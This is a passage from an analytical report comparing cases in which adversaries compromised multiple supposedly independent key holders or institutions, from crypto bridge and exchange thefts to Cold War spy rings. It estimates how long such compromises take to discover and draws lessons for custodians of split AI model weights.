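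On 7 July somebody moved assets worth more than $127 million out of the bridge's wallets. Zhaojun's sister found that someone had logged in to the cloud account from an internet address in Kunming, a city in south-west China. She then moved the remaining assets to her own wallets, which the team described as an attempt to protect them. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts her transfers at about $107 million, but DL News' *Multichain says its CEO Zhaojun was arrested in China* puts them at $220 million. The team said police detained her on 13 July. The next day the team closed the service, but it could not take down its own website and publicly asked the domain company GoDaddy to do so.

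Anyone can check the transfers on the public ledgers. The arrests, the Kunming login, the sister's motives and the ownership of the cloud account rest mainly on the team's word, and the team was blaming two people who could not reply. Its admission about the cloud account is more believable than its other claims because it contradicted the company's promise to its users.

The team did not say who made the first transfer. The opening line of a Blockworks article attributes it to Zhaojun and his sister, but the article's own details do not support this. If the team's dates are right, Zhaojun had been in custody for more than six weeks by then. An insider, an outside thief or someone with access to the confiscated devices could have made the transfer. Michael Kong, Fantom's chief executive, at first dismissed an inside job because Multichain had a thriving business. He later told DL News that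 he could no longer rule it out and had been "a little bit too trusting" of the team.

The courts have not settled the question. Multichain did not defend Fantom's lawsuit, so Fantom won by default in January 2024. That July the court awarded Fantom about $2.19 million, nearly all of it for 4.175 million of Fantom's own coins that Multichain had never returned. The judge, Mohamed Faizal, emphasised that the facts came mainly from Fantom. Fantom suspected that some of the assets had gone to a second Multichain company, which was formed shortly before the theft and had the same director and shareholder as the first, but he made no finding on this.

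Liquidators in Singapore are trying to recover $63 million of the money in USDC, a digital currency that the American company Circle issues and keeps at a value of one dollar. Circle can block individual wallets from using it. A New York bankruptcy court has ordered the company to keep three of the thief's wallets frozen in the meantime, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

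Mikko Ohtamaa, an independent security researcher, told DL News that an audit could easily have revealed the bridge's dependence on one cloud account or one legal entity. He recommended that auditors look beyond the code and ask which legal entities control the keys and how easily someone could seize them by force. A check of company ownership, like the one that exposed WoSign, would not have been enough, because the nodes were linked by a shared hosting account.

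### Bitfinex and BitGo: a co-signer that followed instructions

On 2 August 2016, the Hong Kong exchange Bitfinex lost 119,756 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million. It had been using multisignature wallets from another company, BitGo, because an American regulator had criticised it for keeping customers' money at an address that only Bitfinex controlled. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Hong Kong Bitcoin Exchange BitFinex Loses Nearly 120,000 Bitcoins in Hack*, each customer had a separate address with three keys, any two of which could move the bitcoin. BitGo held one key and Bitfinex held two, one online and one offline.

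This design protected customers against a dishonest or compromised BitGo, which could not move money with its one key. It protected them much less against Bitfinex, which held enough keys to move the money by itself. The separation between the two companies therefore depended on Bitfinex keeping its offline key out of reach and normally asking BitGo for the second signature, which BitGo could refuse for withdrawals above an agreed limit.

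Bitfinex hired a Canadian consultancy, Ledger Labs, to investigate the 2016 hack, but never published the result. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, obtained a version of the report. According to OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023), Ledger Labs found that important operations required two of three security keys and that Bitfinex had put two of the three on the same device. The thief obtained two "security tokens", one linked to a general administrator's email address and the other to that of the finance chief, Giancarlo Devasini. In less than a minute, the thief used them to raise the daily limit on transactions. The theft took a little over three hours.

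The "keys" on the device may have been credentials for changing the account's settings rather than keys for signing bitcoin transactions. A thief with both of Bitfinex's signing keys could have moved the money without BitGo and would have had little reason to change a limit. Raising the limit makes more sense if the thief had only one signing key and needed BitGo to supply the other signature. Protos' *‘Giancarlo’ keys managed poorly says post-hack Bitfinex security report* also describes the compromise of the device as a way around BitGo's withdrawal limits.

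BitGo was not an independent check under either explanation. If the thief had two signing keys, the thief did not need BitGo's signature. If the thief had one, BitGo's system apparently signed whatever the settings allowed, and somebody logged in as Bitfinex could change the settings. A co-signer provides a check only if the party it checks cannot quickly change the rules. A one-day delay before any higher limit took effect, or a phone call to someone whose credentials were not on the device, might have stopped most of the theft.

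Ledger Labs also criticised Bitfinex for keeping no activity logs outside the server and for having no list of approved withdrawal addresses. It did not blame Devasini. OCCRP could not corroborate the findings, and it is unclear whether the device that held two keys was the one the thief entered. Neither Bitfinex nor BitGo disputed that the report was genuine, but Bitfinex called the analysis "incomplete" and "incorrect" and said that negligence by other parties had led to the hack. In its own statement, Bitfinex reserved the right to give a full account after the legal proceedings ended.

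The thief was one man, Ilya Lichtenstein. Federal agents arrested him in New York in 2022 for laundering the bitcoin, and in August 2023 he pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy and admitted that he had carried out the hack. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in November 2024. Ledger Labs had traced the attack to internet addresses in Poland, which he may have used as relays. His plea did not establish which company's mistakes had made the theft possible, but the case is a reason not to assume that only an intelligence service can defeat a threshold scheme.

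### Ronin: how five keys became one target

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game *Axie Infinity*. In March 2022, nine validators (computers that approve transactions) controlled withdrawals from the bridge between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine.

Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so an adversary who broke into the company needed only one more signature. In November 2021 the game had so many players that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator, for help in processing free transactions. The DAO let Sky Mavis obtain signatures on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. By Sky Mavis's account, the intruders took control of its four validators and then used one of its servers to obtain the DAO's signature. On 23 March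 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, together worth about $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group.

The effect of each step is easy to calculate. Suppose again that an adversary has a 5% chance of compromising any given organisation and that the organisations fail independently:

| Who controls the nine keys | Effective threshold | Chance of losing five keys |
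|---|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 5 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Sky Mavis has four and five others have one each | 2 | About 1 in 88 |
| The same, but Sky Mavis can also obtain a fifth signature | 1 | About 1 in 20 |

Most of the protection was already gone before the DAO gave its permission. One company held four keys, so an adversary had to compromise only that company and any one of five other key holders, which is far easier than breaking into five organisations. The permission removed the remaining protection, and it was harder to notice than the concentration of keys because a list of validators and their operators would still have shown the DAO as separate.

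After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. With the old permission gone, an adversary would have had to compromise Sky Mavis and four other operators, so the effective threshold was back to five. But the loss of any two keys would have blocked withdrawals, and Sky Mavis could have blocked them alone. Moving keys out of the company would have raised the effective threshold without these disadvantages.

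### Bybit: separate signers, one false display

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, used separate signers, but the thieves did not need to steal any of their keys. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of a cold wallet, which Bybit kept offline. The transaction had looked like a routine transfer to a warm wallet, which Bybit used for daily business. The thieves took about 401,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion.

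The signers all used software from an outside supplier, Safe, to prepare and view transactions. *The Bybit Hack of 2025*, by Berkowitz, Michels and colleagues, explains that hackers compromised a machine associated with Safe and inserted malicious code into the signing process. The code altered only transactions that met certain criteria, so other customers saw nothing unusual. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said the page had shown the correct destination and Safe's real web address.

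A digital signature proves that the holder of a key signed a particular string of data, but not that the holder understood it. The signers had access to the transaction's raw contents, but these were hard to read. They relied on the page to see what they were approving, so adding signers who looked at the same page would not have helped.

If three independent signers each have a 5% chance of compromise, an adversary who needs all three succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. If there is also a 1% chance that someone falsifies the display the signers share, the overall risk rises to just over 1%, about 80 times as high, and adding signers cannot bring it below 1%. A second program from a different supplier, running on a separate device and decoding each transaction independently, would have forced the thieves to falsify two displays.

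Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the theft to Lazarus. Bybit covered its customers' losses with its own funds and a loan. It also published two forensic investigations, which make the case better evidence than Bitfinex's, for which outsiders still depend largely on a leaked report. Custodians of model weights would face the same problem if they all approved requests through a screen that one company supplied.

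### Binance and Chainflip in 2026

The Bybit theft was probably the largest in the industry's history until 29 October 2026, when thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange by trading volume. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance traced the campaign to June, when an engineer installed a malicious copy of an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed this and replaced the computer, but the intruders had already gathered information about the engineer and other developers.

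In September the thieves approached another engineer with a false job offer. During the second interview, they told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code that Binance's security software did not detect. By 20 October they were spreading to two more computers. Nine days later they used stolen employee credentials to order the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, through Binance's internal signing service. They took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin while the company was investigating, and made about 50 further transactions by other methods. Binance lost time because it had no procedure for revoking the necessary access and had to devise one during the theft.

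In *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Radcliffe quotes the bureau's statement holding North Korea responsible. North Korea denied it. Binance ran the signing service itself, so the theft is weaker evidence about independent key holders than its size suggests. It does show how persistent such an adversary can be. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year, which would make the success rate one in 58. Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, a custodian that faces many of them can have a high risk of theft over a year.

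A much smaller theft three weeks later is more relevant to split model weights. Chainflip, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, divides its signing key among 150 validators and needs 100 of them to produce a signature. White notes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that it also replaces the key every three days. On 21 November a thief took about $12.6 million from two of its vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) found that the signatures were valid but the Chainflip network had never requested them. The thief had used stolen key shares to produce them elsewhere.

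Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarises the company's explanation. The day before the theft, someone registered a new validator and paid the minimum deposit. The validator never joined the group that holds key shares, but registration let it connect directly to that group's machines. The thief then used a flaw in an outside developer's networking library to run code on those machines and copy the shares.

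If each of the 150 validators had a 5% chance of compromise and they failed independently, the chance of losing 100 of them would be less than one in 10^90. That figure doesn't apply here because the validators used the same vulnerable library. Once the thief could compromise one validator, compromising others the same way took little extra effort. The chance of losing 100 was therefore close to the chance that someone would find such a flaw and exploit it before the developers fixed it.

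Replacing the key every three days follows Shamir's advice, but it protects only against an intruder who collects shares slowly, and this thief apparently needed about a day.

The explanation comes from Chainflip's own early investigation, and one operator may run several validators, so the number of separate organisations the thief broke into is unknown. If many of the validators had different operators, this is a joint compromise of a working threshold scheme, and a clearer one than Salt Typhoon, because the thief demonstrably obtained enough shares to use the secret. Multichain's users could have protected themselves by asking who owned the servers, whereas Chainflip's users would have had to ask what software the validators shared.

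### Stolen money leaves a public trace

A blockchain records every transfer on a public ledger, so a theft of funds is usually discovered within hours. Binance noticed the first large transfers while the theft was still under way. But the ledger helps only if someone is watching it, and Sky Mavis learned of the Ronin theft six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw his money.

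The ledger also helps victims recover some of their losses. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen total, and American agents seized bitcoin worth $3.6 billion from the Bitfinex theft after finding the keys in Lichtenstein's online files. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that an outside firm, TRM Labs, traced the money from the Binance theft across ten blockchains within two days.

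None of these records would reveal that someone had copied a file. The ledger showed when money left Binance, but not that intruders had been on an engineer's computer since September. Chainflip's thief also copied the key shares unnoticed, and the company's vaults showed nothing wrong until the thief used the shares. Someone who copied enough shares of a model's weights could rebuild and run the model privately, without making a transfer that would reveal the theft.

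## One espionage service inside several institutions during the Cold War

An adversary can also get into several separate organisations through their staff. Soviet intelligence did this during the Second World War, at the American atomic bomb project and in several British government departments. East Germany later had sources in all three West German intelligence services. In 1985 Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI separately offered secrets to the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence agency.

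In all these cases one government had sources in several institutions, but for different reasons. Sometimes one recruit led to the next, so the first success made the second more likely. In other cases, unconnected people sold secrets to the same government. An estimate that treats the institutions as independent is badly wrong in the first situation but may be roughly right in the second.

### The atomic spies

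The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spread its work over many sites and told most employees only what they needed for their own jobs. At least four Soviet sources worked there:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, was at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years.
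- Theodore Hall, who joined Los Alamos as an 18-year-old physicist in 1944, offered his help to the Soviets while on leave in New York that October. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him that autumn. The FBI arrested him in June 1950, and he received a 15-year sentence.
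- George Koval worked from 1944 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and from 1945 at Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb's trigger. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948, and the public learned what he had done in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

Three of the four spies worked at Los Alamos, so they are weaker evidence about separate sites than four spies at four sites would be. But Fuchs had earlier worked on uranium separation in New York, and Koval saw production work that the Los Alamos spies did not. Koval reported to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, while the other three supplied the civilian service that later became the KGB.

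Fuchs and Hall both described implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives, and neither knew the other was a spy. Soviet officials feared that the Americans were feeding them false designs, so two matching accounts from unconnected people were much more useful than one. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.

The project's internal divisions limited what some of the spies could take. Greenglass knew about the moulds he helped make but could supply only rough sketches of the bomb. But the scientists at Los Alamos discussed their work freely across departments, and Fuchs and Hall could learn most there.

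Investigators came to suspect Fuchs through Venona, an American project that decrypted some of the Soviets' wartime telegrams. This was possible because the Soviets had reused pages of one-time key, much as Turkey's diplomats later reused their key tapes. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, who had collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip in June 1945. Gold led investigators to Greenglass, and Greenglass led them to Rosenberg. Hall had used a different courier, so these confessions did not expose him. Venona did identify him, but the American government wanted to keep the project secret, and the public heard about Hall only after the NSA began releasing the telegrams in 1995.

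### The Cambridge Five

The British case is the clearest example of shared recruitment. Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer in London, recruited Kim Philby in 1934, shortly after Philby had left Cambridge University. Philby suggested two Cambridge friends, and the circle grew from there:

| Person | Main positions | Route to recruitment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | MI6 (foreign intelligence), 1941–51 | Deutsch | Flight to Moscow in 1963 |
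| Donald Maclean | Foreign Office, 1935–51 | Philby's suggestion | Flight in May 1951 |
| Guy Burgess | MI6 briefly, then Foreign Office, 1944–51 | Philby's suggestion | Flight with Maclean |
| Anthony Blunt | MI5 (domestic security), 1940–45 | Burgess | Confession in 1964 in return for immunity; publicly named in 1979 |
| John Cairncross | Foreign Office, Treasury, codebreaking service (1942–43), MI6 | Blunt, who pointed him out | Departure from the civil service after questioning; confession in 1964 |

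The institutions had different heads, offices and duties, but all hired from the same few universities and trusted much the same kind of person. Deutsch looked for young communists who could enter government later, so most of the group were Soviet agents before they had access to any secrets.

Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of recruiting someone in each of two institutions. If the recruitments are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If a recruit in the first institution can bring in a friend from the second half of the time, the chance of both is at least 2.5%, ten times as high. Each institution, looking only at itself, would still estimate its own risk at about 5%.

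Having several sources did not always help Moscow. In 1943 its analysts decided that the group was probably a British deception, partly because its members supplied so much but reported no important British spies in the Soviet Union. Moscow sent officers to London to watch them. It later accepted that they were genuine, but sources who know one another, as these did and Fuchs and Hall did not, are poor confirmation of each other's honesty.

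The spies' connections to one another helped them at first but later exposed them. By 1951, Venona had pointed investigators to Maclean. Philby, then MI6's representative in Washington, knew about the investigation and arranged for Burgess to carry a warning to London. Maclean escaped, but Burgess unexpectedly went with him. Burgess had been living in Philby's house, so his disappearance brought Philby under suspicion and ended Philby's career as an MI6 officer.

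### East Germany and the three West German services

West Germany divided intelligence work among the BND, which gathered intelligence abroad and at the time secretly co-owned Crypto AG; the BfV, which caught spies at home; and the MAD, which protected the armed forces. East Germany's foreign intelligence service obtained help from people in all three:

| Person | Position | How the contact began | How it ended |
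|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriele Gast | BND analyst from 1973 | Recruited in 1968 through a man she met on a research trip to East Germany | Arrest in 1990; six years and nine months in prison |
| Klaus Kuron | BfV officer who ran double agents | Volunteered in 1981 | Surrender in October 1990; 12 years in prison |
| Hansjoachim Tiedge | Senior BfV counterespionage officer | Defected in August 1985, with no known earlier spying | Never returned to West Germany |
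| Joachim Krase | Deputy head of the MAD | Reportedly volunteered | Retirement in 1984 and death in 1988, before his exposure |

The East Germans had to seek out only one of the four, Gast, whom they recruited five years before the BND hired her. The other three came to them. Kuron wanted money, and Tiedge, who drank heavily and was in debt, crossed the border. A well-organised service that people knew how to contact could therefore reach a second and a third institution partly by waiting for volunteers.

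For about two years before Krase retired in 1984, East Germany had a source in each of the three services at the same time. Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American phone companies probably overlapped too, but this is not established in the public record. The German case comes closer to what an adversary would need to defeat a 3-of-3 scheme, although there is no evidence that all three sources could have copied a well-guarded key.

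Tiedge's defection also protected Kuron. Kuron had already told East Germany about agents who were working for the BfV, but arresting them might have revealed that it had a source there. After Tiedge defected in August 1985, East Germany could arrest them because West German investigators would probably blame him. Markus Wolf, who ran the East German service, described this advantage in his memoirs.

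### Ames, Hanssen and the losses of 1985

The KGB had a similar opportunity in Washington on 16 April 1985, when CIA officer Aldrich Ames entered the Soviet embassy and left a letter asking for $50,000. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), he was short of money after his divorce and planned, he said, to sell information he thought worthless and then stop. Within two months, without being asked for more, he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the best Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI. He carried the papers out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency no longer searched employees' packages. He admitted that he named the sources partly because some of them might otherwise have learned of his spying and told the CIA.

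Hanssen had already sold secrets to the GRU from 1979 to 1981. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) recounts that he wrote anonymously to the KGB in October 1985. He soon identified two KGB officers, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, the FBI's most important Soviet sources. Ames had named both men in June, so Moscow now had their names from a second institution. Hanssen's information contributed to the executions of at least three sources, including both officers.

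Either spy's information could have exposed Motorin and Martynov, because people in both the CIA and the FBI knew the two men's identities. Each agency held the whole secret rather than a share of it, so telling a second agency gave the KGB another source for it. The case therefore shows that one service can have insiders in two separate institutions for years, but it does not show that the KGB needed both insiders to do this damage.

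After the arrests, both agencies looked for an explanation. The CIA had a plausible one in Edward Lee Howard, a former employee it had dismissed in 1983, who had also been selling secrets and who fled in September 1985. But he could account for fewer than half of the more than 20 operations the Soviets had uncovered. The CIA also considered compromised communications, a Marine guard who might have let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, and separate mistakes in each case. The KGB encouraged these theories. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame, and made arrested sources contact Americans as if they were still free. In 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that careless methods had exposed several of the lost sources.

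The FBI blamed the CIA. It formed a six-person team to investigate the loss of Motorin and Martynov. As many as 250 employees in the FBI's Washington office alone had probably known about the two men, but the team investigated none of these employees and reported in September 1987 that it had no evidence of a spy in the FBI. A second study, completed in 1988, examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a source inside the CIA was the more likely cause, but Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations.

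Official investigators made a related mistake. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), written before Hanssen was detected, attributed both agencies' losses in 1985 and 1986 to Ames. This was partly right, since Ames had named many of the same people. But finding a spy who explained a loss gave investigators less reason to ask whether someone else had also caused it.

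According to the same report, a joint investigation in 1987 or 1988 would probably have made Ames a suspect. Only about 40 CIA employees had access to all the lost cases, and bank records would have shown that Ames repeatedly deposited large amounts of cash on the business day after meeting a Soviet diplomat. But the CIA did not open its operational files to the FBI, and the FBI did not press for a joint inquiry. The division between the agencies had not kept the KGB out of either one, and it then slowed the search for the KGB's sources.

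Information from a former Communist intelligence officer allowed the FBI to concentrate on Ames in May 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*. Agents arrested him in February 1994, and he received a life sentence. The FBI then looked for another, more damaging spy, but decided early that he worked for the CIA. It pursued an innocent CIA officer for years and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as guilty. Hanssen found records of the investigation on the FBI's computer system in 1999. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that this discovery helped prompt him to start spying again, because he wanted to warn the KGB and save the wrongly accused man. During this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until it received information identifying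 Hanssen in late 2000. It arrested him in February 2001, and he also received a life sentence.

### How typical were these careers?

Famous spies are a poor guide to the ordinary risk, because people remember the ones who went uncaught for a long time. PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department founded after a series of spy cases in 1985, has collected a broader set. Its first study covered 117 Americans. The latest edition, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 and groups them by when the spying began. It starts too late to include the wartime atomic spies.

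| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers, where known | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
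| Attempts and deliveries aimed at the Soviet Union, Russia or the Eastern bloc | 83% | 66% | 13% |

Across the whole period, 120 of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known were volunteers, like Ames and Hanssen. More than half of the volunteers whose first approach is known contacted a foreign embassy, as Ames did. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the other 87, and friends or relatives recruited the remaining 30, as in the Cambridge circle and the Rosenberg family. Blackmail or other coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209.

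The table also suggests that the shared-buyer risk has fallen. In the first period, 83% of attempts and deliveries went to the Soviet Union or its allies, which routinely passed material to Moscow. The chance that two picked at random both went to the Soviet bloc was about 68%. Since 1990, the largest recipients have been China (15 of 77), Russia (nine) and Cuba (seven), and the chance that two picked at random went to the same recipient is about 10%.

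Suppose again that each of two institutions has a 5% chance of employing someone who sells its secrets, and that the sellers act independently. With the early Cold War's mix of buyers, the chance that both sets of secrets reach the same buyer is about 0.17%. With the later spread of buyers, it is about 0.025%. A single dominant buyer makes independent betrayals more dangerous, but it does not create the tenfold increase that a shared circle of recruits could cause. A buyer that pays enough to tempt people who would otherwise have stayed honest would also raise the 5% chance at both institutions.

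The 5% cannot be derived from these figures, because Herbig counts people whose spying became public and does not compare them with everyone who had access to secrets. Her sample also leaves out spies nobody has caught, so it may overstate the decline in long careers. For example, someone who began in 2010 and was still spying undetected in 2015 could not appear in the last column. Even among the known cases, much of the decline between the first two periods came from arrests made before the spy had passed anything on. Of those who did pass something on, about 40% lasted at least five years in each of those periods, and the share fell to 25% only after 1990.

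A list of people with authorised access would have missed many of the latest group, because 44% held no current security clearance. Some of these relied on accomplices, stolen papers or what they remembered from an earlier job, while others passed on information that was not classified.

### Compartments, refusals and early arrests

Espionage services also failed often. The authorities stopped 54 of Herbig's 209 Americans before they had passed anything on. Many in the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money and had little idea how to sell secrets. The FBI has also caught volunteers by posing as the buyer. One man sold sensitive data about a military satellite system for $5,000 to an undercover agent he believed represented China. This method works well against an amateur looking for a buyer, but an employee whom a foreign service has already recruited doesn't need to look for one.

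Restricting access to new Soviet cases may have protected them after the CIA's losses of 1985. In January 1986 the division responsible for Soviet operations sharply reduced the number of people who knew about new cases, and according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence those cases appeared to survive. But Ames had begun full-time language training in October 1985 and left for Rome in July 1986, so he would probably have known less about them anyway. Because the new cases seemed safe, some officials later wrongly concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem.

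Buyers can be suspicious too. Hanssen found this out in July 1993, when he went up to a GRU officer in the man's apartment garage and tried to give him a package about double agents, people the GRU thought were its spies but whom the FBI controlled. The officer refused it and reported the approach, and Russia protested to the American government, apparently believing it was a trap. Hanssen later said he had wanted to know why the GRU was still using double agents he had already exposed to the KGB. If his account is right, the KGB had not passed on a warning that the GRU, another service of the same government, needed.

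## How the compromises were discovered, and after how long

The discovery lag is the time between the start of a compromise and the day its victims or the public learn of it. Robert Hanssen sold secrets on and off for more than 21 years before the FBI arrested him, while Binance noticed the theft of its assets as it was happening. Across the cases, the lag depended mostly on whether the adversary had to do something that other people could see.

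### Fifteen cases compared

In the first group of cases in the table, adversaries secretly listened or copied documents. In the second group, adversaries stole money or forged certificates, and the lag starts at the first theft or forgery because the date of the break-in is often unknown. The last two cases are hidden ties between companies.

| Case | Start | First well-founded public suspicion | Confirmation | Discovery lag | What revealed it |
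|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Listening or copying** | | | | | |
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | March 1994 | February 2020 | 49.7 years | Leaked archive |
| Hanssen | 1979 | None before the arrest | February 2001 | 21–22 years | Information identifying him |
| Ames | April 1985 | None before the arrest | February 1994 | 8.8 years | Former Communist intelligence officer |
| Juniper's altered constant | August 2012 | None about the change itself | December 2015 | 3.3 years | Vendor's code review |
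| Salt Typhoon in American carriers | 2021 or earlier | 2024 | 2024 | About 3 years or more | Unclear for most carriers |
| Athens wiretaps | August 2004 | None | March 2005 | 7 months | Malfunction |
| **Theft or forgery** | | | | | |
| DigiNotar | 10 July 2011 | None | 28 August 2011 | 49 days | User's report |
| Ronin | 23 March 2022 | None | 29 March 2022 | 6 days | User's complaint |
| Comodo | 15 March 2011 | None | 16 March 2011 | About 1 day | Internal check |
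| Bitfinex | 2 August 2016 | None | Same day | Under a day | Visible loss |
| Multichain | 7 July 2023 | None | Same day | Under a day | Visible loss |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | None | Same day | Under a day | Visible loss |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | None | Same day | Under a day | Visible loss |
| **Hidden ties** | | | | | |
| WoSign and StartCom | November 2015 | Undated warning from a former employee | September 2016 | 10 months | Registry search |
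| TrustCor | About 2013 | November 2022 | November 2022 | About 9 years | Registry and domain records |

Omnisec, the second Swiss maker of rigged cipher machines, is missing because nobody has established when it began selling them.

The six lags in the first group are 0.6, 3, 3.3, 8.8, about 21 and 49.7 years, with a median of about 6 years. The seven lags in the second group, rounded down to whole days, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 6 and 49, with a median of less than a day. The ranges do not overlap, since the quickest discovery of secret listening took seven months and the slowest discovery of a theft or forgery took seven weeks.

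The six-year median depends on a few choices. If Juniper's original constant was already exploitable in October 2008, the Juniper lag grows to 7.2 years and the median to 8. Leaving out the two spies lowers the median to just over 3 years. Dating the discovery of Crypto AG's owners from Hans Bühler's television appearance in 1994 halves that lag but does not change the median, because 24 years is still the longest lag in the group.

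The short lags in the second group leave out the time intruders spent inside unnoticed before they did any damage. DigiNotar's intruder had been inside for 72 days when a Gmail user exposed the false certificate, and Binance's intruders had been inside for at least four weeks before they took any money.

### Who made the discovery

The compromised company found the problem itself in five of the fifteen cases: Juniper, Comodo, Bitfinex, Bybit and Binance. Of these, only Juniper is a case of secret listening. Outsiders made or prompted the discovery in eight cases, and the other two, Salt Typhoon and Multichain, are unclear or mixed.

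Outsiders discovered these compromises partly because they had information or skills that the compromised party lacked or had not used. Journalists had the leaked CIA history, Mozilla had foreign company registers, and Ericsson knew how to read a telephone exchange's memory.

Auditors made none of the fifteen discoveries. WoSign's auditor and the laboratory that certified Juniper's software both missed serious problems. Auditors usually check a company against a list of requirements, and a competent adversary can leave everything on the list looking normal. Audits may still have prevented or ended other compromises that never became famous.

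When one party discovered a compromise, the others did not always hear about it. The Greek public learned of the Athens wiretaps about 11 months after Vodafone did, and DigiNotar kept its own discovery quiet for almost six weeks. Swiss intelligence had known who owned Crypto AG for more than 26 years by the time newspapers proved it. According to Crypto Museum, France asked about once a decade to join the operation, and the Germans refused each time. The French could guess what was going on but had no reason to expose it.

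### Why intruders in company networks are found sooner

Security companies report much shorter detection times. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median time an intruder was in a network before anyone detected it (the "dwell time") was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The six-year median for secret listening is about 160 times as long.

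Much of the difference arises because many intruders are criminals who want a ransom, which they cannot collect without telling the victim. In ransomware cases, the attackers informed the victim 44% of the time. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, the organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, a third party told it in 34%, and the attacker told it in 14%.

Spies have no such reason to announce themselves. The median for espionage was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. It was also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained jobs as remote IT workers under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. (This is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull upwards, so it is not directly comparable with the medians.)

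Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that espionage groups also hide where companies rarely look, by putting the BRICKSTORM malware on routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary security software. The malware runs in memory, which leaves investigators few files to examine. The intruders can also use the devices' own functions to copy passing traffic. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who finds an intruder after a year may have no record of the break-in. If the investigator can date only the oldest surviving trace, the measured dwell time will be too short.

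Mandiant's figures measure how long one intruder is in one network before the organisation finds out. The Crypto AG figure covers an operation that ran for decades across many countries, with no intruder to detect because the adversary owned the company. The Athens wiretaps are more like the intrusions Mandiant measures. They went undiscovered for seven months, which is between the espionage median and the BRICKSTORM average and suggests that discovery was not unusually slow for an intrusion of that kind.

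### The cases nobody has found yet

The table can include only compromises that someone has discovered, a limit statisticians call truncation. Long-lasting compromises are therefore more likely to be missing, and the observed lags will tend to be shorter than the true ones.

Suppose that two compromises begin every year from 1987 to 2026, one that will come to light after 5 years and one that will take 30. The true average lag is 17.5 years. By the end of 2026, however, only some of the 80 have come to light:

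| | Began | Discovered by the end of 2026 | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year cases | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 30-year cases | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Somebody who studies the 45 known cases will calculate an average of (35 × 5 + 10 × 30) / 45, or 10.6 years, before discovery. The median of 5 years is even more misleading, because half of all the compromises, including those still unknown, take 30 years.

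The same effect can make discovery seem to have become much faster when nothing has changed. In the example, every known case that began after 1996 took five years to discover. The real table has this problem too, because a compromise that began in 2016 cannot yet have a lag of more than ten years. The gap between Juniper's 3.3 years and Crypto AG's 49.7 is therefore weak evidence that modern compromises are discovered sooner.

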